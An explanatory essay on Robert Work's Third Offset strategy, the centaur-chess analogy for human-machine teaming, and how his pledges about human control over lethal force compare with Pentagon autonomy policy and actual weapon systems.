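# Bob Work's Third Offset strategy and the assurance that machines would not get lethal authority

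## What was the Third Offset strategy?

The Third Offset strategy was an effort by the US Department of Defense, between 2014 and 2017, to regain a military edge over China and Russia. It relied chiefly on artificial intelligence (AI), machines that can act with some independence, and new ways of organising forces around both. Its main author was Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from May 2014 to July 2017. Work had spent 27 years in the Marine Corps, served as Under Secretary of the Navy, and run the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He borrowed the idea of the "centaur" from chess, where a person and a computer work as one player, to illustrate how people and machines might fight together. He also told audiences that the United States would not delegate to a machine lethal authority, the power to decide to use force that may kill. Both ideas were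 part of a larger argument about how to deter a great power.

### The problem, and two earlier answers

By the time Work took office, he thought the United States was losing its lead in guided weapons and in the "battle networks" that direct them. In Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), the transcript of a public conversation, he explained battle networks using the example of Britain's air defences in the Second World War. Radar and spotters with binoculars gathered information, and officers in underground command centres, linked by cable and radio, decided how to respond with fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons. A modern network does the same job with computers, across a whole theatre of war. Work said that Russia and China had now reached "rough parity" in this kind of warfare, and that the US military had never before faced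 an adversary that could see as far as it could and fire as many guided weapons.

Parity would hurt the United States more than its rivals, because the United States usually fights far from home. Work told Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, that most American combat power is based in the United States, so an opponent fighting near its own borders starts with more forces in place and more time to use them. Both rivals had also spent heavily on cyberattack, jamming and anti-satellite weapons to disrupt American networks.

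An offset is a way to counter an opponent's strength without matching it tank for tank. Work counted two in the Cold War and told their history most fully in Work and Palomeros's *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (2015). When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he estimated that NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of holding back 175 Soviet ones. Nobody wanted to pay for that many, so Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons instead, including small battlefield ones. The nuclear threat remained credible until the 1970s, when the Soviet Union caught up in long-range nuclear forces and any first use risked escalating to a general nuclear war.

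The second offset came out of a Pentagon research programme that began in 1973. Its planners thought they could either make nuclear weapons smaller and easier to use or build conventional weapons with "near-zero miss", and the leadership chose the conventional weapons. A project called Assault Breaker joined airborne sensors to missiles that would scatter anti-tank munitions deep behind the front. A successful demonstration, which Work dated to 1982 in one speech and 1977 in another, alarmed the Soviets. Work said that by 1984 the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could match the destructive effect of tactical nuclear ones.

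Work argues that the first offset succeeded because it forced the Soviets to change their plan of attack. They would send wave after wave at a single point, break through, and get into NATO's rear before its leaders dared to use nuclear weapons. But a plan that made NATO's nuclear weapons unusable would also have beaten the offset. The second offset was never used against the Soviet army. Its main public demonstration was the 1991 war against Iraq, in which, Work told the audience at Brookings, only about 8 percent of the weapons dropped were guided. This doesn't disprove the claim that the offsets worked, since their aim was to prevent a war, but it means the claim depends heavily on what Soviet officers believed.

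### From Hagel's announcement to Work's five building blocks

Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, launched the third attempt on 15 November 2014 at the Reagan National Defense Forum. In his speech, *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy* (2014), he announced a "Defense Innovation Initiative" that he expected to develop into a third offset, and put Work in charge of it. President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days later, according to CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014), which described the initiative as Work's "brainchild". The next secretary, Ashton Carter, continued the initiative.

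Hagel's list of promising fields included robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, but AI was not yet the centre of the plan. The emphasis shifted towards AI over the following year, as the Pentagon ran several reviews and the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, studied autonomy. The board's members told Work that AI had reached an inflection point, but admitted that they could not prove it. Work was reassured that three internal efforts agreed about 70 to 75 percent of the time, a figure he gave in the Department of Defense's November 2015 transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*. However, offices in the same department looking at the same trends would probably agree a good deal anyway.

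Work gave the plan its settled form in a speech at CNAS on 14 December 2015, where he named five technological building blocks (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*).

The first part of the strategy was learning machines, which would handle jobs that are too fast or too large for people, such as electronic warfare. When an American aircraft met an unfamiliar radar or radio signal, it used to bring a recording home, and a countermeasure might follow later. Two research programmes, ARC and BLADE, aimed to produce a countermeasure during the same flight.

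The second block, human-machine collaboration, meant using computers to help people make better decisions faster. Work told a story about amateur chess players who beat grandmasters with the help of computers. His military example was the F-35 pilot's helmet, which gathers and displays what the aircraft's sensors pick up in every direction. The third block, assisted human operations, meant equipping soldiers with wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared these aids to the chime that warns a driver when the car drifts out of its lane. He distinguished assisted operations from "enhanced" ones, which modify the soldier. He said adversaries were pursuing enhanced operations, which frightened him.

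Human-machine combat teaming paired crews with unmanned vehicles. The Army had already designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to operate together, and Work expected a single commander to direct whole swarms. (Human-machine teaming, without the "combat", is a handy name for any arrangement in which people and machines share a military task, including the advisory kind.)

The last block was weapons that stay connected to a network and keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, for instance, to find its target without GPS. Work called these weapons "semi-autonomous" when he introduced them and "autonomous" when he summed up a few moments later. US policy distinguishes the two terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated,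 can select and engage targets without further human action. Briefing slides from 2016 on the website of NDIA, a defence industry association, use "semi-autonomous", but Work used "autonomous" in his remarks at Brookings that December.

### Seven missiles, and where the person stands

Work best illustrated how the blocks fit together with the example of an attack on a group of warships. A commander launches seven missiles. One flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. Its sensors pick up something that is not in its library of known defences, and it reports this over the network to a learning machine, which works out a possible response. The mission commander adjusts the proposal, and new instructions then go into the software of the next seven missiles, which should do better than the first. A force that can adapt in the minutes between salvos would beat one that has to send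 its data back to a laboratory. Work conceded that many people in the Pentagon doubted anyone could perfect such a network or protect it, but said he was confident in good design and "learning defenses".

The same example illustrates three terms that are common in arguments about military AI. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to act before it continues, so the new software isn't sent to the missiles until the commander approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the software would go to the missiles unless the commander stepped in. With a human out of the loop, the software would be sent with nobody in a position to intervene.

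Work's commander is in the loop, at least for the change of software. Work left open what the missiles may do on their own during a salvo, once they are in the air and the ships are shooting back. But when he spoke to Eliason, he described with some wonder a human on the loop, who "literally just watches the information flow" as machines communicate with one another, and breaks in when a decision is needed. The slogan "human-machine teaming" covers both arrangements, though they give the person quite different amounts of control.

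### The bet on democracies

The strategy also rested on a theory about political systems, which Work offered at CNAS as a "hypothesis". He suggested that authoritarian governments regard people as the weak link and do not trust them, so they will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", while democracies trust their people and will use machines to make them more effective. He expected young Americans who had grown up with digital technology in a free country to outfight their counterparts from an authoritarian one.

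He gave two pieces of evidence. The first was that the Soviet Union had planned its version of the second offset, the "reconnaissance strike complex", as a fully automatic system, whereas American battle networks developed around chat rooms where a pilot back from a mission could tell the next one what had worked. The second was a remark by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, that it might soon be possible to create a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently.

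This evidence is limited. The Soviet case concerns one state and one design, decades old, and Work did not show that distrust of soldiers was the reason for it; the need for speed could have led to the same plan. Gerasimov was describing what might be possible, not a doctrine. Work said only that China, the larger rival, was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, which the United States was also doing. The same speech contains a counter-example. Work praised Israel's Iron Dome, whose software calculates where incoming rockets will land and holds fire on those that will hit empty ground. Israel is a democracy, and it automated that judgement because there was so little time to make it.

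Work's hypothesis also left little room for a bad outcome. If authoritarian armies responded to American success by giving junior officers more initiative, Work thought that would be good too, because it would make those armies more meritocratic and perhaps, over time, their societies less hostile. He did not address the case in which a rival keeps tight control over its people, automates heavily, and fights better as a result. A year later, at Brookings, he was more careful, saying that authoritarian regimes "may gravitate" towards delegating more to machines.

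### How much money followed

Discussing the 2017 budget at CNAS, Work told his audience to expect something more like $12 billion to $15 billion than $30 billion. The money would fund wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five building blocks were sound. Defense Daily's *DoD Pledges Roughly $13 Billion For Third Offset Strategy Wargaming, Experimentation* and Breaking Defense both interpreted this as spending in that single year.

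The request to Congress was much smaller. Inside Defense put it at $3.6 billion for fiscal 2017 and $18 billion over five years, with more than $6 billion of the work classified. Katherine Blakeley, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, counted only the research areas that belonged to the strategy proper and told Federal News Network that they came to about $1 billion, out of a defence budget of nearly $600 billion. Work's words suggest that his $12 billion to $15 billion was for one year, in which case the fiscal 2017 request was less than a third of his lowest figure. Blakeley treated the range as a five-year total, which fits the request much better.

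The sums were small partly by design. Work wanted demonstrations that would persuade people, as Assault Breaker had, and he wanted the next administration to choose among them. But this approach left the follow-on work unfunded. At Brookings, weeks before the change of president, Work listed advances in unmanned systems, learning machines and autonomous weapons and said the budget did not have the "tails", or funding for later years, to sustain them.

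### Could rivals simply copy it?

Criticism began within days of Hagel's speech. In *The Third Offset* (2014), James Carafano of the conservative Heritage Foundation called the plan "fairy dust". He argued that a strategy cannot rest on technology nobody has yet, because breakthroughs do not arrive on demand, and that relying on a single strength easily creates a single point of failure. He also read the history differently from Work. In his account, the Soviets matched Eisenhower's nuclear build-up, leaving only an arms race.

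Some of what Work said supported the critics. The second offset had drawn on electronics that the Pentagon knew the Soviets could not reproduce, but AI was coming from commercial firms and would be available to everybody. He therefore promised only a temporary advantage and said he did not mind "fast followers" as long as the United States was a fast leader. He rejected the complaint that the plan was a technology shopping list, repeatedly saying that an offset consists of new units and new ways of fighting, which technology makes possible. The record partly supports him. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) reprinted the six points of Hagel's founding memorandum, and only one is about developing technology. The others cover leadership, wargaming, operational concepts, wider participation and business practices. However, the five building blocks are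 all technologies, and Work usually presented them first.

Work's favourite parallel was the period between the world wars, when every major power had radios, aircraft and engines, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. At the Reagan forum he contrasted the US Navy's carrier crews, who experimented constantly and won at Midway six months after Pearl Harbor, with its submariners, who had never considered what would happen if they had to sink merchant ships without restriction. The submariners went to war with a bad torpedo and commanders trained as scouts, and they needed two years to recover.

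This answers the charge of gadgetry well, but the charge of copying less well, since a rival can reorganise too. When the journalist Sydney Freedberg asked at CNAS whether America had anything that China or Russia could not duplicate, Work promised a marked advantage in people at the start, but not a lasting one. His other example from between the wars, blitzkrieg, fits badly with his hypothesis about democracies, because the army that developed it served Hitler. The Germans combined tanks, aircraft and radio, and trained their soldiers in "mission command", which leaves subordinates free to decide how to carry out an order.

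## Does centaur chess show that people and machines fight better together?

Work took his chess story from Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, as Kasparov described in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each using a PC running chess software. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With the computers, they drew 3–3, because the software caught both players' tactical mistakes and cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

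### Two amateurs from New Hampshire

The tournament that Work cited took place in 2005 on Playchess, the online server of the German company ChessBase. It was a "freestyle" event, which anyone could enter, alone or in a team, with any computers they liked. Groups of strong grandmasters entered with several computers at once. Two Hydra machines, supercomputers built for chess, also entered. Both went out before the quarter-finals, which ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called the shock of the event. With four contenders left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

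Four days later two amateurs won the final. Steven Cramton, 28, coached soccer and ran the snowboarding programme at a New Hampshire school, and had a US Chess Federation rating of 1685. Zackary Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator, was rated 1381 or 1398 (ChessBase printed both). These ratings are typical of club players. The pair used three ordinary PCs, one lent by Cramton's father. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own computers and a partner rated above 2600, by 2.5 points to 1.5.

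The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually started with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from agreement among their engines (the programs that analyse positions). Each man then explored different lines. When one of them found a strong line, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position and where it went wrong.

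Preparation mattered as much. In the only decisive game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of games on the server. After fifteen moves they had more time on the clock than when the game began, because each move added 15 seconds. Later they rejected a move that nearly every engine preferred because they thought another would do more to disrupt Dobrov's plan.

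Kasparov concluded that process had decided the tournament. In his account, weak players with computers and a better process had beaten strong computers and, more remarkably, strong players with computers and a worse process. One win and three draws are little evidence for that conclusion. Cramton and Stephen were also weak only when they played unaided, and were experts at preparing openings and cross-checking engines, the skills the tournament tested.

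### What Work changed

Work told the story at least three times in 2015, first at the Army War College in April, when he credited the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over*. In *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, Pellerin (2015) paraphrased him as saying that a person with a machine "always beats a machine and always beats a person". The "always" may not be Work's word, but the claim was wrong in any case. A 32-processor machine playing by itself had beaten plenty of human-computer teams to come first in the qualifier for the sixth freestyle event (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), though such teams did finish ahead of it in the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

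At the Reagan forum in November, Work said the amateurs won $20,000 "against a field of supercomputers and grandmasters", according to the Department of Defense transcript. ChessBase gave the first prize as $10,000. More importantly, Work left out the grandmasters' computers, which makes the final sound like a contest between a centaur and unaided opponents, when both finalists were centaurs.

At CNAS in December, Work attributed success to "the strategic analysis of a human, combined with the tactical acuity of a computer". Kasparov had used much the same words about an earlier stage of the tournament, when strong players with laptops were beating Hydra. That combination can't explain the result of the final, because Dobrov's side also had human strategy and computer tactics.

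None of the three versions mentions process, which is odd because Kasparov's lesson would have helped Work answer the critics who called his plan a technology shopping list. But the full story fits poorly with his argument that better people would give the United States its edge. In the final the better chess players lost, and at León the computers erased most of the difference between two champions. If both sides in a war have good machines, the machines could also erase most of one side's advantage in soldiers. Kasparov also said that creativity counted for more once the computers were handling tactics, so Work could have replied that a different kind of talent would matter more.

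### What happened next in chess

The engines kept improving. In August 2005, two months after the amateurs' win, IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) compared human grandmasters to the hopeless boxers promoters used to match against champions. By 2010, Kasparov wrote, a $50 home PC program would crush most grandmasters.

The Elo rating system gives a sense of what such gaps mean. It converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

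E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. If the opponent is 800 points stronger, D/400 is 2, 10 squared is 100, and E is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Over a hundred games the weaker player would expect about one point, for example from two draws and 98 losses. The published ratings of the best engines and the best human players today are roughly 800 points apart.

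However, engine ratings come from games between engines, and human ratings from games between people. The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 200 points to every engine would widen the apparent gap with humans without changing any prediction about games between engines. By his national rating, Cramton could have expected to score about half a point in a hundred games against a 2600 player. But Playchess rated whatever combination of people and computers played under each account. For the decisive game of the 2005 final, it displayed 1936 for the amateurs' account and 1810 for Dobrov's, which made the amateurs favourites, with an expected score of 67 percent.

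A chess engine that could easily beat its human partner might still play better with that partner's help, if the partner knew when to overrule it. Cramton and Stephen thought they could overcome the "horizon effect", in which a program stops calculating just before the trouble arrives. But the partner has to be right more often than wrong when overruling the engine, and that gets harder as the engine improves.

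In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2013) looked for the human contribution by comparing the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with those in about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. He judged the moves with a newer engine, Stockfish 4. Freestyle teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. If agreement with an engine is a fair measure of good chess, the centaurs' lead was already uneven in the years when they were winning. Stockfish has become far stronger since 2013, which leaves a human partner much less to correct.

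### From the board to the battlefield

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Kasparov called it a "100 percent information game" and contrasted it with poker, where players hide their cards and bluff. The 2005 finalists had an hour each plus 15 seconds a move, and the winners still complained that they often had too little time to resolve complicated positions.

War is much less forgiving than chess. At CNAS, Work said that Ukrainian commanders came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of switching on their radios. Russian jamming brought down Ukrainian drones and interfered with shells' fuses so that they failed to explode. Cramton faced no such interference when he played chess with a laptop. In war, a human and machine working together can lose their link or receive false information through it, and a missile arriving at Mach 6 leaves no time to compare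 three engines.

But some of these differences favour the human. Work argued at the Reagan forum that automated systems run on "algorithms based on old data", while a thinking enemy changes strategy all the time. In April he had said that "a thinking adversary is always going to develop a counter", according to the Department of Defense's *Army War College Strategy Conference* transcript. Chess engines beat thinking opponents too, but those opponents can't invent a new piece or move the edge of the board. An enemy in war can make comparable changes, and then a person who notices that the situation has changed may be worth more than a machine that has mastered the old situation.

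Work himself weakened this argument by promising machines that would learn during the mission, which would make old data less of a handicap. Noticing that something has changed also takes time, and he expected time to run out first. According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, the centaur model did not extend to defence against missiles or cyberattacks, where people are too slow to intervene. It fits planning and intelligence work better because their pace is closer to that of chess.

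Chess also cannot test whether the plan would deter anyone. In *Man, the Machine, and War* (War on the Rocks, 2015), Adam Elkus noted that Work's supporters often called the offset a "competitive strategy", meant to convince opponents that opposing the United States would not be worth it. Deterrence depends on what Chinese and Russian leaders believe, and the results of chess games on Playchess may not influence them.

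### Centaurs or minotaurs?

Paul Scharre did the most to bring the centaur idea into military thinking. He ran a CNAS programme on future warfare that Work had founded, and had spent a lot of time with Work before Work left for the Pentagon, so their views were hardly independent. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), Scharre wrote that hybrid teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well". The claim about chess was already doubtful in 2015, and even if it were true, it would not follow that hybrid teams will be the best in combat.

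Scharre had a better argument, which doesn't depend on chess. He told Breaking Defense that machines bring precision and reliability, while people bring robustness and flexibility. His example was C-RAM, an American radar-directed gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without supervision, but US doctrine requires a human to approve each target so that the gun doesn't hit friendly forces. The operator can help without being a better shot, by having information the gun lacks, such as which aircraft are friendly. In chess, both partners work on the same problem, and the machine is much better at it.

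Work was willing to extend the idea further. He told reporters that Paul Kaminski, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, had suggested letting a fighter pilot turn knobs to assign tasks to four unmanned wingmen. One possible task was to scan a sector and launch a weapon if no friendly identification signal came back. The pilot would set this rule and leave the aircraft to apply it, whereas the human player in centaur chess approves every move.

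Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that the centaur, with its human head and animal body, is the wrong metaphor because machines will often direct the humans. They prefer the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. They argue that AI is already better at many of the mental tasks of war, such as identifying and ranking targets, than robots are at physical tasks such as crossing mud, clearing buildings or loading guns, so it will often be easier to replace the commander than the soldier. Their civilian example is the Amazon warehouse, where software tells workers what to fetch and from where. The military version would be a gun crew that loads and maintains a weapon while a computer picks the targets.

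Sparrow and Henschke argue that a machine can end up in command without anyone deciding to put it there. Soldiers might get a headset that marks threats and is usually right. People tend to defer to a reliable machine, a habit known as automation bias, and a soldier who ignores good advice puts the whole squad at risk. In time, soldiers come to treat the advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, which Scharre presents as a model centaur, may already be a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to overrule it.

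They offer no data on how often C-RAM operators refuse a target, which would settle the matter. Their argument also assumes that robotics will keep lagging behind AI. And they concede that the contrast is overdrawn, because an AI squad leader might answer to a human officer, so a team can be a minotaur at one level and part of a centaur at the next. Still, they identify a real gap in the chess analogy, since Cramton and Stephen could ignore their engines whenever they liked and risked only losing a game.

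### Experiments on human-AI teams

Researchers outside the military have tested many times whether people and machines perform better together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

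On average, combinations of people and machines outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine, and people who are bad at it don't. In more than 95 percent of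 the systems, the person made the final decision, as in centaur chess.

Most of that AI predates today's chatbots. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. The new analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and results varied widely between studies.

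The update also partly supports Kasparov. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation and the experiments differed in other ways. Scharre's version of C-RAM divides the work this way, with the gun aiming and the operator deciding whether it may fire.

The subjects of these experiments included doctors, students and online crowdworkers, so the averages can't predict how a missile crew would perform. But they weaken the claim that combining people with machines is enough to improve results. When the machine performs better than the person, giving the person the final say will often make the result worse than the machine's alone. There can be good reasons to accept that loss. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that beating the unaided person is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and the combinations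 usually meet it.

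## What did Work say about lethal authority, and what did the words leave out?

Between December 2015 and May 2017, Work repeatedly said that people would keep the power to decide on lethal force. He usually added an exception for fights that move too fast for people, but he didn't always describe it the same way, and sometimes he left it out.

### Seven statements in eighteen months

At CNAS in December 2015, Work said the Pentagon strongly believed that humans "should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force". He immediately added that a force under attack at machine speed would want a machine to protect it. His examples were Iron Dome and cyber defence.

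Two months later, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech*, he said people would have to rely on machines in missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber. People could still decide beforehand how much the machine may do on its own. He pointed out that the Navy already worked this way. Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, has an automatic setting for heavy raids, in which "you'll let the machine decide which threats to go after" and how many missiles to fire. In the same interview he spoke of making sure that "the human is always in the loop", though a ship on that setting has a human on the loop at best.

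Work's best-known statement came on 30 March 2016, in a public conversation with the columnist David Ignatius at the Washington Post. The NZ Herald quoted him as saying, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." He would delegate authority only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. This time he didn't mention missile defence, the exception most likely to kill someone, though he may only have been giving examples. His exact wording is also uncertain, because the printed quotation has an ellipsis in the middle of the exception and the press used just a few sentences from an event that CNAS's *Securing Tomorrow* (2016) had listed as lasting 45 minutes.

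Work hedged the promise that same morning. He said the Pentagon hadn't "fully figured out" autonomous machines. He also said that a competitor might be more willing to delegate to machines, and that "we will have to make decisions on how we best can compete". AFP's report, *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), centred on that last remark. When Work said "we will not", he was stating what the United States intended at the time, and he could imagine circumstances in which that would change.

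Work was most emphatic in Brussels, a month after the terrorist attacks there. In his *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he said humans "will always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force, period." He then made an exception. If 60 missiles are coming in, he said, no human can sort them out, so "the human will make the decision, but the machine protects", doing exactly what it was programmed to do. He ruled out a weapon that goes out on the battlefield, looks over a crowd and picks a person to shoot. That promise is much narrower than "period" suggests, because it doesn't cover the weapons that fall between a missile shield and a robot that hunts individuals.

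On 2 May Work told the Atlantic Council that he thought of Iron Man, a machine that makes a person more powerful while the person stays in control, rather than the Terminator (Defense One, *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, 2016). Scharre's briefing slides, *Ground Robotics*, also quote him asking that month how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the Terminators turn out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". The slide gives neither the occasion nor an answer.

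In October, Work left out the exception. He told the New York Times that "there will always be a man in the loop" on decisions over life and death. Perlongo (2016) quoted the remark in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*, on the robotics site Robohub. Taken literally, the remark was false when Work made it, since he had explained in February that Aegis could choose its own targets.

Work gave his most useful explanation in May 2017, at an AI conference at the Applied Physics Laboratory. According to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear*, he told the audience, "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit." He then described a weapon whose operators would give it five targets in order of priority. If it couldn't find the fifth, it would not be allowed to kill something else, and would have to dive into the ocean or destroy itself. Nobody needs to watch this weapon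 after launch, so if it is compatible with "a man in the loop", the man does his part beforehand, by drawing up the list. Work added that "at this time" the Pentagon did not want weapons that make targeting decisions themselves.

### What the written policy required

When Work spoke, the Pentagon already had a policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09. The original text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "lethal authority".

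The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected, can go through the ordinary approval process even if they are lethal. So can autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to counter, as long as a human supervises the weapons and they do not select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment can also go through the ordinary process.

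For any other use of autonomy, two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that realistic tests support it, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The directive therefore sets a procedure for approving lethal autonomous weapons and does not ban them.

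Work's three exceptions closely match this structure, so they were not improvised. Missile defence falls in the supervised category, electronic warfare falls largely in the non-lethal one, and cyber operations are outside the directive. He left out the senior review, through which the department could approve an autonomous weapon that fitted none of his exceptions. He also didn't mention that the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who was Work himself from 2014 to 2017, could waive most of that review in cases of urgent military need.

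The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier directive that January and kept its sentence about human judgment. The department's news service said the core was unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*), while Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up the old ambiguities.

Some of the changes still matter. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, went through the new text line by line. He had led the group that drafted the original, so he knew where it had caused confusion, but he was not a neutral judge of it. He thought the most important clarification was a definition of "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A weapon that someone sends out to destroy any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, however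 carefully that person chose the model.

The new text also limits weapons by area as well as time, and requires a new review when an approved weapon changes substantially. Other changes loosened the rules. Supervised autonomous weapons may now defend uncrewed vehicles without senior review, and the people supervising them do not have to be on site. Any one of the three reviewing officials can now request a waiver, instead of all three together. The new waiver clause also drops the old rule that the legal review could not be waived, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews.

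### Who picks the target?

In April 2021, nearly four years after leaving the Pentagon, Work published *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* through CNAS. The paper's history of American weapons gives four good tests of his 2016 sentence.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the machine chooses | Category under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
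| CBU-105 bomb | A group of enemy vehicles | Which vehicles in the group to hit | Semi-autonomous |
| CAPTOR mine | Where to lay it and when to activate it | Which submarine to attack | None, because the directive excludes mines |
| LOCAAS loitering weapon | The search area and the types of target | What to attack inside the area | Autonomous |
| Aegis in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and whether to override it | Which threats to shoot at, and with how many missiles | Autonomous, with human supervision |

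The CBU-105 fits the sentence best. It glides over a target group and releases 40 submunitions called skeets, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. US forces used it in Iraq in 2003. A person has decided to destroy that group of vehicles, and the skeets only select individual vehicles within it. The fit depends on the group being what the person thinks it is, since a skeet can't get a person's decision about a vehicle that drove up after the bomb left the aircraft.

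CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, is harder to reconcile with the 2016 sentence. The mine sat anchored in deep water with its own sonar, ignored surface ships, and was designed to release a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. Work considered the risk of a mistake extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. That is a good argument for the mine's safety, but the mine would still select the target, without any person knowing the submarine was there. CAPTOR is consistent with the 2016 sentence only if laying the mine counts as the lethal decision.

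The sentence is hardest to apply to LOCAAS, which the Pentagon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. Its operators would have chosen an area and a type of target without knowing whether any launchers were there. A data link would have let a person check each attack, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam. The Pentagon tested LOCAAS successfully but never fielded it, because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high. Work cites that decision as proof of American caution, and it is fair evidence.

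Aegis in automatic mode contradicts the March sentence as the newspaper printed it, unless "like cyber or electronic warfare" was meant to include missile defence. It is consistent with what Work said in February and in Brussels. However, "missile defence" makes the exception sound less lethal than it is, because Aegis also defends ships against aircraft. The directive's rule against selecting humans as targets still allows attacks that could kill people. Scharre explains that the permitted targets are objects, and his examples include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside.

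### What Work wrote in 2021

By 2021 Work was vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government-appointed panel led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. That January, Dastin and Dave reported in *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* that the panel's draft advised the United States to refuse any ban on AI-powered autonomous weapons, but to leave the launch of nuclear warheads to humans. Work said he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people, and so to cause fewer casualties through mistaken identity. He called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis."

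The words "at least" and "hypothesis" show that Work was calling for the idea to be tested, not for the weapons to be used. But in 2016 he had treated human control as the ethical position and speed as the reason for exceptions. Now he was arguing that it might be morally wrong to leave the choice of target to people if machines turned out to be better at it.

The CNAS paper that followed in April proposed seven principles. Under the first three, a human chain of command must oversee any use of these weapons, only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, and nobody can transfer responsibility for that decision to a machine. The fourth requires whoever authorises or operates the weapon to know enough about it, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.

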